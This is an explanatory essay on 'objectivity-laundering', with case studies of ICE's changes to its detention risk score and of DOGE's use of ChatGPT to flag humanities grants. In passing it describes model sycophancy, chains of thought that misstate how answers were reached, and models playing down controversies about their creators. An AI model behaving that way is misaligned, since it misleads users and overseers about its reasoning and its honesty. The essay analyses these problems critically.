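# Objectivity-laundering and how to detect it in AI outputs

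## What does it mean for an AI output to encode a conclusion already reached?

Objectivity-laundering is using an AI system or scoring tool to present a conclusion someone had already reached as the neutral result of analysis. Suppose the director of a state health agency has decided to end a programme that sends nurses to visit new parents. Staff paste the programme's records into an AI model, add that the agency "needs to justify closing low-value services", and ask for an assessment. The model returns four orderly pages recommending closure. The agency publishes them as an independent AI review, and when parents complain, the director answers that the analysis did not support keeping the programme.

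Closure may be the right decision, but the four pages would have recommended it almost regardless of what the records contained, and the agency told the public otherwise. The director's agency is the *principal*, meaning the person or body on whose behalf someone builds, configures or prompts the system. Closure is the *predetermined conclusion*, a result the principal had decided on before the system examined the case.

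"Objectivity-laundering" is not a standard term. Philosophers, lawyers and programmers have coined several related terms, but most are too broad or too narrow to fit the nurse case.

### Scores, models and prompts

A scoring system turns facts about a case into a number by a fixed rule. The simplest kind assigns points to each fact and adds them up. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts consult at sentencing, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten for the likelihood of further crimes. Thresholds divide scores into categories, such as "medium" and "high" risk, and each category comes with a recommendation that an official may follow or override. A principal who wants a certain result can change the points, the thresholds or the recommendations, and the new rule then applies to every later case. Changes to a US immigration risk score altered its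 detention recommendations in this way.

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time, then trained further by its developer to answer questions and follow instructions. It receives the records, the question and any hint about the answer the user hopes for as one stretch of text, and any part of that text can influence the output. Whoever deploys the model can also place a system prompt before the conversation, which contains standing instructions that the people affected often never see.

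Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This passage may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it reads as if it does. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of AI in government, gives the example of a system that denies a benefit claim and then cites factors that did not determine the denial. Any official use of a model's stated reasons carries this risk, including the use of ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants in the United States.

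### Older and neighbouring ideas

Officials relied on the authority of numbers long before they had computers. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public bodies took up quantification largely because they needed legitimacy. Unelected officials can easily be accused of arbitrariness and bias, and a decision made by explicit rule at least looks impersonal. In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter observed that tacit judgement works best inside tightly knit groups, while explicit and impersonal reasoning suits audiences far outside them.

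None of that is dishonest in itself, but one of Porter's cases closely resembles the nurse programme. Jerome Ravetz retells it in "In Numbers We Trust", his review of the book for *Issues in Science and Technology*. During the New Deal, the US Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers fought each other with cost-benefit analyses. The Bureau's analyses matched its mandate for irrigation, and the Corps's matched its mandate for flood control. The embarrassment pushed the government towards increasingly elaborate standard routines for calculating costs and benefits.

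People extend some of this trust to AI systems. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) collects studies showing this. In one, participants in medical scenarios saw AI systems as "objective, secure and impartial" even where the systems reproduced biases in their training data. In another, people thought algorithmic decisions were less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human ones. The second finding matters more for laundering, because a principal with a predetermined conclusion needs to deflect suspicion about motive. Developers also encourage this trust. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) contrasts xAI's description of its Grok model as "truth-seeking", and similar statements by xAI's rivals, with the paper's own finding that some AI systems play down controversies involving their creators.

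Critics have different names for this borrowed authority. *Mathwashing*, as Rycroft-Smith and Macey use the word in *Handwashing and mathwashing* (2020), means lending credibility to an argument or a course of action by appealing to mathematical authority. It covers both a sincere minister who overstates what an epidemic model can show and a cynical one who had already chosen the policy. *Bias laundering* goes back to the programmer Maciej Cegłowski's talk *The Moral Economy of Tech* (Idle Words, 2016), which described machine learning as "like money laundering for bias". The usual illustration is a policing tool that learns from records of over-policed Black neighbourhoods. Its neutral arithmetic makes the output look unbiased even though the records are biased, and this can happen without anyone wanting a particular result.

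*Masking*, a term from Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), does require intent. It means deliberately using data mining to discriminate while hiding the motive. For instance, an employer might infer from innocuous data who belongs to a protected group and then screen those people out. Masking has a similar structure to objectivity-laundering but covers only discrimination, whereas the director who wants to close a nurse programme may have no prejudice against anyone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* adds *value laundering*, in which an agency passes a contestable political choice through an opaque system to make the choice look like a technical finding.

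Philosophers have worked out one of these ideas in much more detail than the rest. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, define *agency laundering* by five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. An agent is morally responsible for some domain.
2. The agent ensures that some other process, person or entity has a causal part in what happens there.
3. The agent credits that other party, openly or by implication, with qualities such as relevance, neutrality or reliability.
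4. The agent thereby obscures how far the agent's own actions caused the outcome.
5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for events in the domain.

The main example from Rubel and coauthors involves no technology. A department chair at the imaginary Cheese State University wants to abolish "phlogiston studies" and has the power to do it, but fears the anger of the phlogistologists. So the chair hands the curriculum to a committee and picks members who already want the subject gone. When people complain, the chair says the committee decided. Rubel and coauthors think the deepest wrong is that the chair's colleagues can no longer ask for the chair's real reasons, because all they can see the chair do is create a committee.

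"Democratic Chair" differs in one detail. The chair again opposes phlogiston studies and knows that any full committee will vote against them, but sets up a committee out of a commitment to shared government. This chair has laundered nothing, because the delegation is real and the chair can truthfully explain it. So knowing the result in advance is not enough for laundering, and an agency that fully expects an unfavorable review can still commission an honest one.

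The nurse programme meets all five conditions, but agency laundering and objectivity-laundering do not always coincide. Rubel and colleagues count Facebook as an agency launderer because it pointed to its algorithms after reporters found that advertisers could target a category of self-described "Jew haters". But nobody at Facebook had settled on that category in advance, so there was no predetermined conclusion to launder. Conversely, a lobby group might prompt a model to condemn a law and publish the result as neutral analysis. The group has no authority over the law, and it is at least arguable whether the first condition holds. But the group has misreported where a conclusion came from, which is the core of objectivity-laundering.

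### A simple formal picture

Let *e* stand for the evidence in a case, *g* for the principal's wish about the result, and *Y* for the output. A system that can respond to both computes

Y = f(e, g).

Laundering is present when *Y* depends on *g* and barely on *e*, but the principal presents *Y* as though it depended on *e* alone (*Y* = f(*e*)).

Two tests follow from this. The *evidence-change test* compares f(e, g) with f(e′, g) to see whether the output changes when facts that ought to matter change and the instructions stay fixed. The *instruction-change test* compares f(e, g) with f(e, g′) to see whether the output changes when the principal's stated or implied wish is removed or reversed and the facts stay fixed. A laundered output hardly changes in the first test and changes a good deal in the second.

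Language models can give different answers to the same text on different runs, so a tester has to compare frequencies. Here are invented results for the nurse programme, with twenty runs in each cell and the number of runs that recommend closure:

| Records in the file | Prompt includes the agency's wish to close | Prompt states no wish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual records (weak results) | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
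| Altered records (strong results) | 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

With the wish in the prompt, replacing weak results with strong ones changes the closure rate by only 5 percentage points. Without the wish, the same replacement changes it by 55 points, so the model can use the evidence, but the wish overrides it. On the actual records (top row), deleting the wish lowers the closure rate from 100% to 70%, so closure is still the more common recommendation. The director could truthfully say that a neutral prompt would probably have given the same answer. That defends the decision, but the published review was still worthless as evidence for it, because strong records would have produced nearly the same review.

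Either test can mislead when run alone. An output may stay the same when the evidence changes because the tool is crude, or because the law makes the changed facts irrelevant. An output may also properly change when the instructions do. For example, telling a model to give cost twice the weight of health outcomes should change its ranking of programmes. The claim that *Y* follows *e* alone appears in press releases, decision letters and court filings rather than in *f* itself, so a tester who studies only the system will not find it.

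The formula also doesn't show some of the routes by which *g* can get in. A tester can easily delete a wish typed into a prompt, but if a designer has built the wish into a scoring formula's weights, or a developer has trained it into a model, it is part of *f* itself, and the tester needs an earlier version of the system or a way to rebuild it. The principal can also select the evidence, leaving the good years out of the file. The model may then respond faithfully to everything it receives and pass both tests, because the laundering happened before it ran. Or the principal can ask ten times and publish the one agreeable answer, much as the chair at Cheese State picked the agreeable committee.

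### Error, bias, advocacy and open policy

An honest analyst can publish a bad result with great confidence. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes one version of this as "confidence laundering", in which an AI system makes weak evidence look rigorous by formatting it like rigorous work, while the analyst typically believes the method is sound. In such cases *Y* still depends on *e*, though badly, and there need be no *g*.

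One of that paper's examples is harder to classify. An analyst asks a model whether some data meet the assumptions of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. The model confidently answers yes because the question's wording reveals which answer the analyst hopes for. This is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want, and the instruction-change test would detect it. But the analyst only hoped for that result and had not settled on it. The two tests cannot distinguish a hope from a decision, so evidence of which it was has to come from what people wrote and said beforehand. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder agency by accident. Objectivity-laundering, as defined here, requires at least that the principal reached the conclusion first.

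Unintended bias differs from a conclusion already reached because the output does not depend on anyone wanting a particular result, and it still changes with the evidence, though in the wrong proportions. A scheme that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 1996, summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sorts bias in computer systems by whether it originates in social institutions and practices, technical constraints, or the context of use. A tool with any of these faults may treat people very unfairly. Auditors look for this kind of bias by comparing outcomes across groups, but a gap between groups does not establish laundering.

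Open advocacy does not meet the last clause of the definition. When a lawyer uses a language model to draft the best case for a client, the text follows *g* almost entirely, but readers of legal briefs know this. Similarly, the health agency would not have misled anyone about the origin of its four pages if it had titled them "The case for closure".

The same holds for a policy that a principal states openly and applies by machine. In *Taming the Golem*, Tene and Polonetsky (2017) separate "policy-neutral" algorithms, which have no active editorial hand, from "policy-directed" ones, which a company designs to advance an agenda. They accept policy-directed algorithms if companies disclose them, so a search engine that removes opposing viewpoints should tell its users. They want a public account of the policy but do not ask for source code. On this view, the agency could announce that it will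 close every programme above a certain cost per family and let software find them. Parents could then challenge the cost limit that decided their case.

However, disclosure comes in degrees. When A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades and published a 319-page report on it. A student could call the algorithm unfair without accusing Ofqual of hiding that it had set the grade. But an exercise in *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) asks how accessible those 319 pages were to the public. The question is fair, because a policy that only specialists can find in a document is disclosed only to them.

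### The objection that no tool is neutral

A critic may say that every output encodes somebody's conclusion, because every system carries its maker's choices. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that designers decide what a system is for, which data it uses and what it puts out, and that none of these decisions is neutral. Where designers leave them implicit, it adds, many of the hidden assumptions almost certainly favour the designer. If that is right, encoding a conclusion does not distinguish "laundered" outputs from honest ones, and calling an output "laundered" merely expresses dislike of the result.

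Tene and Polonetsky accept the premise, which is true, but reply that it "proves too much". They point to the anger in 2016 over reports that Facebook's staff had edited its "Trending Topics" list to suppress conservative news. Users who had assumed that software filled the list objected to undisclosed editing by people of something that looked automatic. They were not naive about all human influence on software. The label "policy-neutral" still seems too generous for any real algorithm, but the reply does not depend on that label.

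Objectivity-laundering is wrong because it misreports what decided the case. A maker's choices shape *f*, but even if many of those choices are contestable, the evidence can still settle the result in a particular case. A principal who names those choices has told the truth about how the result was reached, even if the choices are bad. An institution can admit such choices without losing its authority. Ravetz noted in Issues in Science and Technology that in environmental risk assessment everyone knows that values and assumptions influence the calculations, and that the field is stronger for admitting it.

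The objection is still partly right when it is hard to tell whether someone chose a general rule or a particular result. Suppose the health agency doubles the weight on cost in its scoring formula, applies the new formula to all forty of its programmes, and publishes it. This is a policy if the director chose the new weight out of concern for the budget, but it is laundering if the staff tried one weight after another until the nurse programme fell below the threshold. The published formula is the same in both cases, so a reader could distinguish them only by seeing the earlier drafts or the messages that went with them.

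## How did changes to a US immigration risk score alter its detention advice?

In the United States, immigration detention is a civil measure. The government holds people while it decides whether to deport them, and the Supreme Court has accepted this because some of them might endanger others or miss their hearings. Congress has made detention mandatory for certain groups, including people facing deportation over particular crimes. For everyone else, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides case by case. By early 2013, ICE had given its officers nationwide a scoring program, the Risk Classification Assessment, to advise them on these decisions.

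DHS built the tool after critics inside and outside government complained that civil detention had become indistinguishable from prison. *The Human Factor*, a study of how officers used the tool, says it was meant to bring "objectivity, efficiency and accuracy" to detention decisions. Advocates for immigrants hoped it would also reduce detention by recommending release for people who posed little risk. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the tool's scoring rules for the first time and concluded that ICE had turned it into a tool of punishment with a "veneer of risk".

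ICE ran the assessment on roughly 350,000 to 450,000 people a year, but for most of those in custody the score had little effect on whether they were detained. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, found that about 18% of people in ICE custody were held under the mandatory detention law for crimes, and almost 55% were in some expedited process with no hearing scheduled before an immigration judge. Almost 20% were detained even though the law allowed ICE to release them on bond, which is money a person deposits in order to leave. The changes described below mattered most to this last group.

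### How points become advice

When ICE takes someone into custody, an officer runs the program, which pulls the person's criminal record from databases. The officer adds answers about health, family and home, and the program then calculates a public-safety score and a flight-risk score.

In the first version, an offence added 2 public-safety points if its severity was low, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if highest. Most convictions counted for less as they aged, so a moderate one fell from 4 points to 3 after five years and to 1 after fifteen. Suspected gang membership added 7 points. A total of 0 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

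Ties to the community subtracted points from the flight score, so it could go below zero. Living with immediate family subtracted 1 point, and having a US-citizen spouse or child subtracted 2. Three or more earlier "voluntary returns" out of the country added 5. A score of −5 or lower meant low risk, −4 to 1 medium, and 2 or more high.

A grid turned the two levels into detention advice. The table shows three versions of the grid for people who had no removal order and no charge that made detention mandatory.

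| Public safety, flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low, medium | Supervisor to determine | Release | Supervisor to determine |
| Low, high | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
| Medium, low | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
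| Medium, medium | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain without bond |
| Medium, high | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond |
| High, low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond |
| High, medium | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High, high | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

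A supervisor always made the final decision, but had to write down a reason for overriding advice to release or detain. "Supervisor to determine" gave no advice, so a supervisor could detain the person without overriding anything or explaining why.

### One conviction, two risk levels

Suppose ICE arrests a father who has one conviction, from three years ago, for possessing cocaine. He has lived for years at the same address with his family, including a child who is a US citizen, and he has a work permit and valid identification. ICE charges him with unlawful entry only. (If it had charged him as deportable for the drug conviction, the program would have advised detention whatever his score.)

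If an officer assesses him in December 2013, possession is a low-severity offence worth 2 points, and his public-safety risk is low. His ties and documents bring his flight score to −6, or −5 if the officer adds a point for past drug use. Either score means a low flight risk, and with both risks low, the program recommends release.

In January 2014 ICE moved drug possession, except for marijuana, from low to moderate severity and lowered the top of the low-risk band from 4 points to 3. If the officer assesses the father that February, he has 4 points and is rated a medium risk to public safety, though he has done nothing new. The new version gives more weight to family and a stable home, so his flight score is even better than before, but the advice is now "supervisor to determine".

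Neither change alone would have raised him to medium risk. He would still have been low risk with 4 points under the old threshold, or with 2 points under the new one. The evidence *e* stayed the same, and ICE replaced the rule *f*. Anyone looking only at his 2014 assessment would have seen a medium-risk rating, with no sign that the same record had been rated low risk a few weeks before.

### Why ICE changed the scores in 2014

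The reason was that supervisors kept disagreeing with the program. In February 2013 they were overriding about 25% of its recommendations. The program was hardly lenient: it recommended release outright in 0.8% of cases and detention without bond in 47%. But supervisors detained 76% without bond. (They also released 10%, probably for the most part people on whom the program had given no advice.)

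In a memo obtained by Evans and Koulish, ICE headquarters told its field offices that the new scores in the 2014 revision would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the "actual Detain/Release decisions" that staff were making. Headquarters expected fewer overrides as a result. According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, a 2015 DHS review put the override rate at nearly 22% in the tool's first year and 7.6% after the changes.

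That isn't necessarily an improvement in accuracy, though it looks like one. ICE had introduced the score so that risk would guide officers' decisions. Once the agency adjusted the score to fit those decisions, agreement between the two no longer showed that the decisions followed risk. The override rate could also fall without any decision changing, because a supervisor's decision to detain the father would have counted as an override in 2013 but not in 2014.

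Evans and Koulish found no sign that people the tool had rated low risk had committed new crimes after release. ICE based the change on what supervisors had been doing. It raised the father's danger rating, when it could have left him at low risk and set the program to refer everyone with a drug conviction to a supervisor, which would have stated the policy openly.

The revision was also more lenient in some ways. ICE downgraded petty larceny and illegal re-entry from moderate to low severity, cut the points for gang membership from 7 to 5, and tripled the credit for living with family or at a stable address. The program now recommended release for people with low public-safety risk and medium flight risk. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) shows the effect in the New York City area. Among people there who were not subject to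 mandatory detention, the program recommended release for 61 of 5,159 in 2013 and 292 of 3,920 in 2014. Actual releases rose from 19% to 26%.

The 2014 revision therefore looks like an attempt to reproduce what supervisors already did, rather than simply to increase detention. Supervisors had been detaining people with criminal records and releasing some people with families and clean records. But for a person with a drug conviction, the agency's existing habit still determined the risk level.

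### Is it wrong to calibrate a tool to experienced staff?

ICE's changes have a reasonable defence. Designers often adjust a tool when experienced staff keep rejecting its advice, because the staff may know something that the tool leaves out. DHS admitted from the start that this one left out a lot, including threats to national security and how long someone had lived in the country lawfully. Evans and Koulish themselves accept that adapting the algorithm "is not inherently problematic". Chugh (2022) goes further and argues that risk tools can improve due process for immigrant detainees, despite heavy criticism of ICE's version.

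One early correction supports the defence, because it fixed a real mistake that overrides had exposed. The largest cause of overrides in February 2013 was expedited removal, a fast procedure in which officers can order deportation without a hearing. The law makes detention mandatory in these cases, but the program was suggesting bond. Supervisors overrode those suggestions, and ICE fixed the program within months.

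The second largest cause of overrides was drunk driving. Some field offices detained everyone with a drunk-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. A supervisor following such a rule was applying local policy and had no special insight into the person's risk. Copying those decisions into the score made the policy look like a measurement.

The way the tool scored drunk driving is suspicious. For the decision to detain or release, a drunk-driving charge counted for 7 points, the same as intentional homicide. For the choice of security level inside the detention centre, the tool left out those 7 points and scored the offence by its ordinary severity, which was low. Evans and Koulish argue that a true measure of danger would not vary with its use. Drunk driving may be an exception, since a drunk driver threatens people on the road and not other detainees, but that doesn't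 explain why a charge alone should score the same as homicide.

Evidence that the points predicted anything would settle the matter. ICE could have checked how often released people with a given score missed hearings or committed crimes, and then adjusted the weights.

### What the records request produced

The scoring rules became public only through a long fight under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to US government records. Koulish and a colleague had obtained some individual case summaries from the Baltimore office, but these showed only the risk levels, not how the program reached them. In late 2014 Evans, Koulish and others filed five requests for the method and the national results. DHS replied that it had "no records responsive" to the requests for the risk algorithm and the mandatory detention rules, although it had described the tool to Congress.

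The group sued in the federal court in Minnesota in 2016 and signed a settlement the day before Donald Trump took office in January 2017. DHS finished handing over the material in May 2018. It came to more than 1,700 pages, plus spreadsheets and a training course, and included:

- the points for every factor, the severity of every offence, and the changes to both
- memos to staff about the major revisions
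- summary results for 1.4 million assessments
- detailed results for 2,500 assessments, including the supervisors' final decisions

The group had also asked for the data validating the choice of risk factors and their weights, and for the evidence behind the changes. It received no document showing where the risk logic came from. ICE told officers in its guide that the method followed "current industry standard risk assessment techniques", but the release contained no explanation of that standard and no evidence that ICE had compared scores with outcomes.

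This gap is strong evidence, but not proof, that no validation took place. DHS certified that it had produced everything on three subjects, including guidance on overrides, but validation was not one of them. Still, an agency with a study showing that its scores worked would have had a strong reason to produce it.

The release also exposed what seems to be an ordinary programming error. The tool treated people facing deportation for violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, which the law does not require. Evans and Koulish think this may have affected thousands of people. There is no sign that anyone wanted that result, but neither the detainees nor their lawyers could have found the error, because ICE did not show the assessment to them or to immigration judges.

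### Flight risk becomes a date

The 2015 revision is easier to judge than the 2014 one. In November 2014, President Obama announced new enforcement priorities, which included people who had entered the country unlawfully after 1 January 2014. In February 2015, ICE rebuilt the flight score around that cutoff date.

Unlawful entry after the cut-off now added 14 points, and 9 were enough for high risk. Community ties could subtract at most 6 points, so even a recent entrant with every possible tie scored 8, the top of the medium band, and nobody in this group could be rated low risk. The "flight risk" score also stopped counting a history of absconding, which had previously added points.

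In the new grid, ICE removed bond from the program's recommendations and increased the number of risk combinations that led to detention without bond from two of nine to five. The father in the example would still have received "supervisor to determine" if he had entered before 2014. A man with the same conviction, home and family who had entered in spring 2014 would have been rated a high flight risk, and the program would have recommended detaining him without bond.

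Some of the 2015 changes again lowered the risk score. For instance, most traffic offences now added zero points, whereas two recent ones had previously been enough for a medium public-safety rating. This was a sensible correction, since immigrants in some states could not get a driving licence.

The new score gave the same 14 points to a recent arrival living with a citizen spouse as to one living alone. Recent arrivals may be more likely to flee if they have fewer ties, but the old score already measured ties directly. Evans and Koulish also cite court data showing that the vast majority of newly arrived asylum seekers attended their initial hearings.

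The priorities were public, and an ICE guide for staff listed them beside the program's typical advice, but the "risk" label was misleading. The government could have announced that it would detain recent arrivals because they were a priority, but civil detention must be based on danger or flight risk. When government lawyers openly argued in bond hearings for detaining people to deter others from coming, a federal court rejected the argument. This shows why the label was useful, though it doesn't prove that anyone chose it to avoid a legal challenge.

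The effect was large in New York, where the share of people detained without bond, among those ICE was free to release, rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015. Supervisors set bond for 559 people in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016.

### The end of the release recommendation

On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed "release" from the program's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed the program to make about two-thirds fewer referrals. The program then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

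This version fails the evidence-change test by design. No facts about a person, however favourable, could produce advice to release them. ICE still collected those facts and classified people as low, medium or high risk.

As in 2014, staff began departing from the tool's advice before the tool changed. Koulish and Evans found that New York supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people with low public-safety risk in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the new version stopped giving the advice they were rejecting.

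That sequence raises the possibility that the software merely recorded a policy officers were already carrying out. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tested this by comparing decisions just before and just after the change. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell suddenly on 5 June from around 10% to around 5%, which should not have happened if officers had already stopped releasing people.

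Before the change, officers overrode advice to release well over half the time but almost never overrode advice to detain. After detention became the standard advice, they still followed it nearly as often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule the few officers who chose release. Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of simultaneous changes to the flight-risk scores, but together they changed detention outcomes.

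### Velesaca v. Decker

The best-known figures on the change come from *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action that lawyers filed on 28 February 2020 on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had arrested. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had requested ICE's New York data in July 2018 and sued for it that December, separately from the Minnesota case. The class action complaint, available as The Intercept's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020), alleged that the office had adopted a secret "No-Release Policy". It reported that ICE released about 47% of low-risk people between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% between June 2017 and September 2019.

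The NYCLU data that Koulish and Evans analysed show a similar result. Among people with low scores for both public safety and flight, ICE detained 35% (116 of 331) without bond in 2014 and 96% (158 of 164) in 2018. (The text of their report rounds the later figure up to 100%.) Much of the increase came earlier than the complaint's comparison suggests. The share detained was 76% in 2015, 61% in 2016 and 86% in 2017. The complaint's 47% release rate is an average over years in which the rate had already fallen sharply, so the 2017 software change can't account for the whole drop from 47% to 3%.

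According to the complaint, about 40% of people detained in New York who got a hearing before an immigration judge won release on bond, while ICE had set bond for fewer than one person in a thousand since mid-2017. The judges considered the cases weeks or months later, often with a lawyer present, so the two decisions were not identical, but differences in the evidence can't easily explain such a large gap.

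The federal court in Manhattan issued a preliminary injunction against the policy later in 2020. The parties settled in March 2022, and the court approved the agreement. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the settlement secured a fair release assessment for everyone ICE arrests, according to PoliticsNY. The case ended without a final judgment on whether ICE had rigged the tool.

### The tool today

Little is public about how ICE uses the assessment now. NYCLU's web page on *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* still says that the program "now automatically recommends" detention for everyone, but the page is undated and its figures stop in 2019. The scoring rules that Evans and Koulish obtained cover only the first five years. Immigration lawyers continue to criticise such tools. For example, *Detained by Design* (Khanal, 2026) criticises them in humanitarian cases.

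The score may matter less than it did. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, by early 2026 the administration was denying release to people who had long lived in the country by classing them as "applicants for admission", for whom detention is mandatory. ICE had previously detained such people only if it considered them dangerous or likely to flee. The Brennan Center calls the legal theory questionable, but it is an open claim about what the law requires, so a judge can reject it without first obtaining a scoring table.

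## What did court discovery show about the use of ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants?

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects. Scholars, museums and libraries apply for grants, experts review the applications, a council of mostly private citizens gives advice, and the agency's chair decides. The NEH almost never cancels a grant it has awarded. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about twenty years at the agency, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, in which the recipients had broken the terms of the grant.

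In the first three days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. Two officials in their twenties had chosen which grants to cancel, partly with ChatGPT. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body President Trump had created that January, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

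Scholarly associations and authors sued in New York and won in May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Lawyers could ask the man who wrote the prompt what he had wanted from it, whereas the researchers who obtained ICE's scoring rules had to infer the agency's motives from memos and tables.

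### The lists that came first

Trump signed two of the executive orders behind the cancellations on 20 January 2025. One required agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants for environmental justice and for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a broad label for efforts to include groups that institutions have tended to exclude. The other required agencies to stop funding "gender ideology". A third order, on 26 February, gave agency heads 30 days to review existing grants in consultation with DOGE.

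NEH staff started their own review before DOGE arrived. They went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office in 2021 and rated each one's connection to the subjects in the January orders as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A". Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination, but the review itself produced only an inventory.

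The two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". He built a spreadsheet from the results, with categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels were subjective. One of the "craziest" grants paid for a virtual-reality tour of Mesa Verde and another historic site, with Native American voices as guides.

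On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a second spreadsheet, titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unspent. He wrote that this money could "presumably be clawed back". Wolfson sent Fox and Cavanaugh the staff ratings the next day, so they had a list of grants they disliked and a sum of money to recover before they had seen any assessment by the agency.

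This doesn't prove that they had decided on every grant by 12 March. They used the staff ratings as a starting point, and about 40 Biden-era grants survived. But McDonald testified that the aim, as he understood it, was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. They could reach that conclusion about the whole group of grants without reading any applications.

### One question, 1,162 times

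Fox next turned to the grants that staff had marked "N/A". He testified that he wanted to "isolate" additional grants "to terminate". According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly organisations and the lead plaintiff, he submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to answer "factually" in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation.

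Fox gave the model no definition of DEI and did not know how it would interpret the term. He also did nothing to ensure that its interpretation wouldn't result in racial discrimination. Two readers with different definitions of DEI could give opposite answers about the same grant, each correct under their own definition.

The January order was aimed at grants that provide or advance DEI, and NEH staff had rated how far each grant promoted it. Fox instead asked whether grants "relate at all" to DEI, which is a much lower bar. A book attacking DEI programmes relates to DEI, and so does a neutral history of them. An honest and careful reader who took Fox's question literally would have answered "Yes" to many grants that the order did not cover.

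For each project, Fox gave the model only the short description from the NEH's spreadsheet, and neither he nor Cavanaugh looked at the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh defended the descriptions as "thorough". They were probably enough to tell what a project was about, but not to judge its methods or merit, which the prompt did not ask about.

The format hid how weak the basis was because it didn't allow answers like "unclear" or "slightly", so faint and strong connections both came out as "Yes". ChatGPT gave its reason after its answer, so writing the explanation could not have helped it decide, unless the version Fox used did some reasoning first. ACLS also quotes a final instruction, missing from the judge's version of the prompt, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". The instruction concerns only style, but it suggests that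 Fox was preparing text for other people to read.

The choice of which grants to submit to ChatGPT mattered as much as the wording. ACLS reports that Fox accepted all of the staff's DEI flags and used ChatGPT to look for more among the remaining grants. A grant could therefore escape the label only if both the staff and ChatGPT cleared it. As an invented example, suppose staff wrongly flag 10% of the grants unrelated to DEI, and ChatGPT wrongly flags 30% of the unrelated grants that staff cleared. Together they wrongly flag 37% (10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%). Nobody rechecked the grants that staff had flagged, which might have rescued some flagged by mistake.

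### The answers

ChatGPT answered "Yes" for some projects about a minority. One grant supported a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, after the American Civil War. ChatGPT's reason was that the film covers an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". When lawyers asked Fox whether he agreed that this made the film DEI, he said he did because "It's focused on a singular race."

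Other answers seem to depend on a single word. A whaling museum wanted to design an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT replied that an "inclusive and impactful experience" fits DEI principles. McMahon ridiculed this answer, but it is almost defensible, since the question was whether the text relates *at all* to DEI.

A third group is hard to defend on any reading. ChatGPT flagged the restoration of Albany's oldest surviving house from the Dutch colonial period because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities over building codes and waste. The stated reason only summarised the project and added "#DEI".

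ChatGPT answered "Yes" to a project that would have held discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans. It answered "No" to one that would have brought veterans and other people in West Texas together to read literature about war, with the explanation that the project "focuses on veterans". The pair resembles an unplanned evidence-change test. The descriptions differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the answers depended partly on the text and that ethnicity could change them.

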